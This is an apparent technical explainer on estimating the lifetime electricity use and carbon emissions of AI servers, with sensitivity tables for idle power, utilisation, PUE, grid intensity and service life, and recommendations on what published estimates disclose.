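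Five years is a reasonable central assumption for the service life of an AI server, with three and six years as alternatives. When electricity accounts for most of the emissions, the lifetime total rises almost in proportion to service life. For a v6e at 366 g/kWh, extending the life from three to six years raises the total from about 3,570 to 6,450 kg per chip, but lowers average emissions per year of service by only 10 per cent, from 1,190 to 1,075 kg.

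### Why shorter lives lower the national forecast

In Smith and colleagues' national model, American data centres use 649 TWh of electricity in 2030 if AI servers last five years on average, and 590 TWh if they last four. This does not mean that replacing servers sooner would save 59 TWh.

The model estimates the number of servers in use by adding up recent shipments. Suppose manufacturers ship 100 servers every year. With a five-year life, 500 are running at any time, and with a four-year life, 400 are. Shortening the life from five years to four therefore reduces both electricity use and the amount of computing by 20 per cent. Emissions from electricity per unit of work stay the same, while manufacturing emissions per unit of work rise by 25 per cent, because each server works for four years instead of five.

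In the actual forecast, the shorter four-year life reduces the number of AI servers in 2030 from nearly 19 million to 16 million. The reduction is less than a fifth because shipments are growing, which makes the oldest machines a small part of the total. Smith and colleagues keep shipments the same in both cases because, they argue, current orders already reflect how long buyers expect servers to last. The four-year case represents uncertainty about how many of the shipped servers will still be running, not a decision by operators to replace them sooner.

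If operators retired servers after four years but still needed the same amount of computing, they would have to replace the 3 million missing machines. Making the replacements would emit 7 to 14 million tonnes, if manufacturing each one emitted as much as making one of Google's TPU machines (2.3 to 4.7 tonnes). The replacements would also use much of the 59 TWh, minus any savings from better efficiency.

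## How much each assumption changes the estimate

Service life is the last input to the central formula. Suppose an AI server has a rated power of 10 kW and, for simplicity, draws exactly that at full load. It draws 20 per cent of its rated power when idle and runs at 20 per cent utilisation. It stays on for five years in a building with a PUE of 1.2, on a grid with a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh.

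| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idle power | 0.20 × 10 kW | 2 kW |
| Average power | 2 + 0.20 × (10 − 2) | 3.6 kW |
| Server's electricity in a year | 3.6 kW × 8,760 h | 31,536 kWh |
| Including the building's overhead | 31,536 × 1.2 | 37,843 kWh |
| Emissions in a year | 37,843 × 400 ÷ 1,000 | 15,137 kg CO2e |
| Emissions over five years | 15,137 × 5 | 75,686 kg, or about 76 tonnes |

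The idle power, utilisation and service life are the values Smith and colleagues use for American inference servers in 2030. If the server is always either idle or fully busy, idle hours account for 1.6 kW of its 3.6 kW average power, or 44 per cent of its electricity use.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Average power | Five-year total | Difference |
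|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 kW | 76 t | |
| Idle power 30% of rated power | 4.4 kW | 93 t | +22% |
| Idle power 50% of rated power | 6.0 kW | 126 t | +67% |
| Utilisation 40% | 5.2 kW | 109 t | +44% |
| Utilisation 80% | 8.4 kW | 177 t | +133% |
| Full rated power at all hours | 10.0 kW | 210 t | +178% |
| Full-load power 80% of rated power | 3.2 kW | 67 t | −11% |
| PUE 1.1 | 3.6 kW | 69 t | −8% |
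| PUE 1.5 | 3.6 kW | 95 t | +25% |
| Grid at 30 g/kWh | 3.6 kW | 5.7 t | −92.5% |
| Grid at 600 g/kWh | 3.6 kW | 114 t | +50% |
| Intensity falls 5% a year from 400 g/kWh | 3.6 kW | 68 t | −10% |
| Service life 4 years | 3.6 kW | 61 t | −20% |
| Service life 6 years | 3.6 kW | 91 t | +20% |

Grid carbon intensity has the widest range, with total emissions 20 times as high at 600 g/kWh as at 30 g/kWh, but knowing the server's location removes most of that range. Utilisation is harder to determine, because an analyst who knows that a server does inference still has to choose between 20 and 40 per cent. The row for idle power at 50 per cent shows an unlikely extreme.

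Assuming that servers draw full rated power at all hours is the worst shortcut in the table. For the GPUs that Lei and colleagues monitored, a similar assumption, constant running at TDP, would have given 2.4 times the energy actually used.

The total changes in proportion to PUE, carbon intensity and service life, but a 1 per cent error in utilisation changes it by only 0.44 per cent, because 2 kW of the server's power draw does not depend on load. Utilisation still changes the total more than PUE does over the ranges tested, because its plausible values differ by a factor of four, while those of PUE differ by less than a factor of 1.4.

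The effect of changing one assumption also depends on the values of the others. Idle power matters much less on a busy server, for example, and raising PUE from 1.2 to 1.5 adds 19 tonnes on a grid at 400 g/kWh but only 1.4 tonnes on one at 30 g/kWh.

### Errors that multiply and errors that cancel

An analyst with little information might assume full rated power at all hours, a PUE of 1.5 and a grid at 600 g/kWh. These assumptions raise the total by factors of 2.78, 1.25 and 1.5. Together they give

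75.7 t × 2.78 × 1.25 × 1.5 ≈ 394 t

which is more than five times the original estimate.

Smaller errors add up too. If average power, carbon intensity and service life are each 20 per cent too high, the total is 73 per cent too high, at 131 tonnes. If all three are 20 per cent too low, it is 49 per cent too low, at 39 tonnes. When the errors are unrelated, some will usually offset others, and the typical combined error is closer to

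$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.35$$

or 35 per cent. Smith and colleagues call their range of −20 to +30 per cent for national electricity use a "stress test" because it sets every uncertain input to its extreme at once, which they consider unlikely. They hold full-load power and PUE constant, on the grounds that they have reliable measurements or simulations for both.

Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. Suppose the server's true full-load power is 8 kW, but the analyst uses the 10 kW rating and omits PUE. The first error alone makes the estimate 12.5 per cent too high and the second alone makes it 17 per cent too low, so together they make it only 6 per cent too low. Correcting only the PUE error makes the estimate worse, because it is then 12.5 per cent too high.

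In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) studied all the computing behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. They assumed a PUE of 1.25 and average GPU utilisation of 95 per cent, then tested how other values would change the project's total electricity use.

| | GPU utilisation 50% | GPU utilisation 80% | GPU utilisation 95% |
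|---|---|---|---|
| PUE 1.10 | −36% | −20% | −12% |
| PUE 1.25 | −27% | −9% | |
| PUE 1.40 | −18% | +2% | +12% |

The changes in PUE and utilisation reinforce each other when PUE is 1.10 and utilisation is 50 per cent, but almost cancel when they are 1.40 and 80 per cent. Nearly halving GPU utilisation cuts electricity use by only 27 per cent, because the calculation treats about 3.8 kW of each server's power as constant.

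Emissions vary less than electricity use in this study, because manufacturing accounts for a third of total emissions on France's clean grid. The combination that cuts electricity use by 36 per cent cuts total emissions by 24 per cent. Keeping the hardware for six years instead of four lowers the project's total by 11 per cent, since each hour of computing is then assigned a smaller share of the manufacturing emissions. A longer service life has the opposite effect for the illustrative server.

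An analyst can also calculate the result many times, each time drawing an input from a range of probable values. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which estimates the impact of AI video generation, does this for PUE and carbon intensity. Its intensities for European grids have a mean of 192 g/kWh but a median of 154 g/kWh, because a few countries have much dirtier electricity than the rest. For the illustrative server, the mean gives 36 tonnes and the median 29. A result based on the mean would therefore be too high for most European locations.

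Such a calculation covers uncertainty in the inputs but not in the formula. Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues (2026) point out in *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* that varying the numbers cannot always reveal errors in the method. For example, if power does not rise in a straight line with load, trying a thousand values of utilisation will not correct an average calculated as if it did.

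### The same server per unit of work

Raising utilisation to 80 per cent more than doubles the server's emissions but quadruples the work it does, again measured in hours at full load.

| Utilisation | Five-year total | Work over five years | Emissions per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76 t | 8,760 units | 8.6 kg |
| 40% | 109 t | 17,520 units | 6.2 kg |
| 80% | 177 t | 35,040 units | 5.0 kg |

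Ranking the servers by emissions per unit of work instead of total emissions reverses their order. The busiest server has the highest total but emits 42 per cent less per unit of work than the least busy one.

In a life-cycle assessment, the functional unit is the service being measured. According to *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026), published figures for AI are not comparable unless they use standard functional units or consistent boundaries. The right unit depends on the question. Someone choosing hardware might use Schneider and colleagues' compute carbon intensity (emissions per operation), while someone buying a chatbot service would want emissions per request or per token. Kim and colleagues define emissions per request as the energy used over a period, multiplied by carbon intensity and divided by the number of requests in that period.

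An estimate must measure energy and work over the same hours. *WattGPU* (2026), which predicts the power and speed of GPUs running language models, warns against multiplying a server's average power by the time between tokens. Average power includes pauses between requests, but the time between tokens includes only time spent generating text, so the product omits much of the energy used between requests.

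### What an estimate must disclose

A server's emissions total of 76 tonnes could come from 189,000 kWh at 400 g/kWh or 2.5 million kWh at 30 g/kWh. Publishing the electricity use separately distinguishes these cases and lets readers recalculate the emissions for another grid. To recalculate the electricity use as well, they need the other inputs.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The equipment covered, and whether the total includes manufacturing |
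| Power | Idle and full-load power, and whether each is a measurement or a rating |
| Load | Utilisation, what the word means here, and the hours the server is on |
| PUE | The value, its period, and whether it is a reading, a design figure or an industry average |
| Carbon intensity | The grid, year, gases and accounting method, with any projection for later years |
| Service life | The number of years and the reason for choosing it |
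| Result | Electricity in kWh, emissions, and a range for both |

Kim and colleagues also ask analysts to report where and how often they measured power. They recommend keeping operational and embodied emissions separate.

The Moshi study shows how useful full disclosure is. López-Rauhut and colleagues list 3.26 million GPU-hours on eight-GPU servers, which is 407,500 server-hours. Their power figures for the GPUs, CPUs, memory and other parts add up to about 9.25 kW per server. They allow 11 per cent for networking, storage and cluster management, and use a carbon intensity of 41 g/kWh for France:

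407,500 h × 9.25 kW × 1.11 × 1.25 ≈ 5.23 million kWh

5.23 million kWh × 41 g/kWh ≈ 214 tonnes

This matches their published electricity figure and is within 1 per cent of their 213 tonnes.

The assumed server power of 9.25 kW seems high, at 91 per cent of the rated power. The highest average that Newkirk and colleagues found for a training job on such a server was 7.79 kW. Using that figure lowers the Moshi project's electricity emissions to about 181 tonnes. The same method gives 3,200 tonnes for a site in Poland, where López-Rauhut and colleagues put the grid's carbon intensity at 612 g/kWh.

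### How published estimates measure up

Few studies disclose this much. *From Cradle to Cloud* reviews 61 works from 2019 to 2025, of which 31 quantify the impact of training and 36 that of deployment and inference. Typical studies of training rely on TDP and only sometimes apply PUE. Few papers record GPU utilisation, and few industrial reports on live services include idle capacity, cooling and server components other than the accelerators. Idle power and utilisation can change the illustrative total by more than half, yet they are among the inputs least often reported.

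PUE appears more often, but many of the values are generic. The review reports that researchers commonly assume 1.5 to 1.8, while those who leave PUE out are in effect using 1.0. For the illustrative server, these assumptions give estimates from 63 to 114 tonnes. PUE at a modern AI facility is usually between 1.1 and 1.2, so both 1.0 and 1.8 are poor choices.

Some papers use the average American carbon intensity to keep their data centre's location private. An operator can have good commercial reasons for this, but the national average is about three times the carbon intensity of the grid in upstate New York. Reporting the electricity use would at least let readers calculate emissions for several grids without learning the location.

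Most of the 61 works also draw their boundaries too narrowly. Only 20 cover hardware manufacturing, and only 8 treat experimentation as a separate stage. Many papers report only the final training run. For Moshi, counting only the training of the final models would have left out more than 96 per cent of the computing.

The review recommends that studies of training report at least GPU-hours, average power, the PUE and grid assumptions, and whether the figure covers the device or the whole facility. Those details are enough to recalculate the estimate for a training run. A lifetime estimate for a server also needs its idle hours and service life, which GPU-hours do not include.

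Measuring tools such as CodeCarbon and CarbonTracker make some of this reporting easier, but according to the review, their results also depend on assumptions about boundaries, overhead and carbon intensity. Corlay and colleagues add that estimates need version numbers. Some of them were presenting results from Ecologits, an online footprint calculator for AI models, when an update changed the figures significantly, and they could not restore the earlier version to reproduce their results. They also found that Falk and colleagues, in their A100 study, name the 2022 edition of the NegaOctet database without saying how readers can obtain it. The consortium behind the database no longer sells it.

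Analysts will still have to guess some inputs, but they can label them as guesses. *Measured from the feed* lists the inputs that have no outside source, including the mix of GPUs in use and the share of time they are active, and tells readers to treat them as assumptions.
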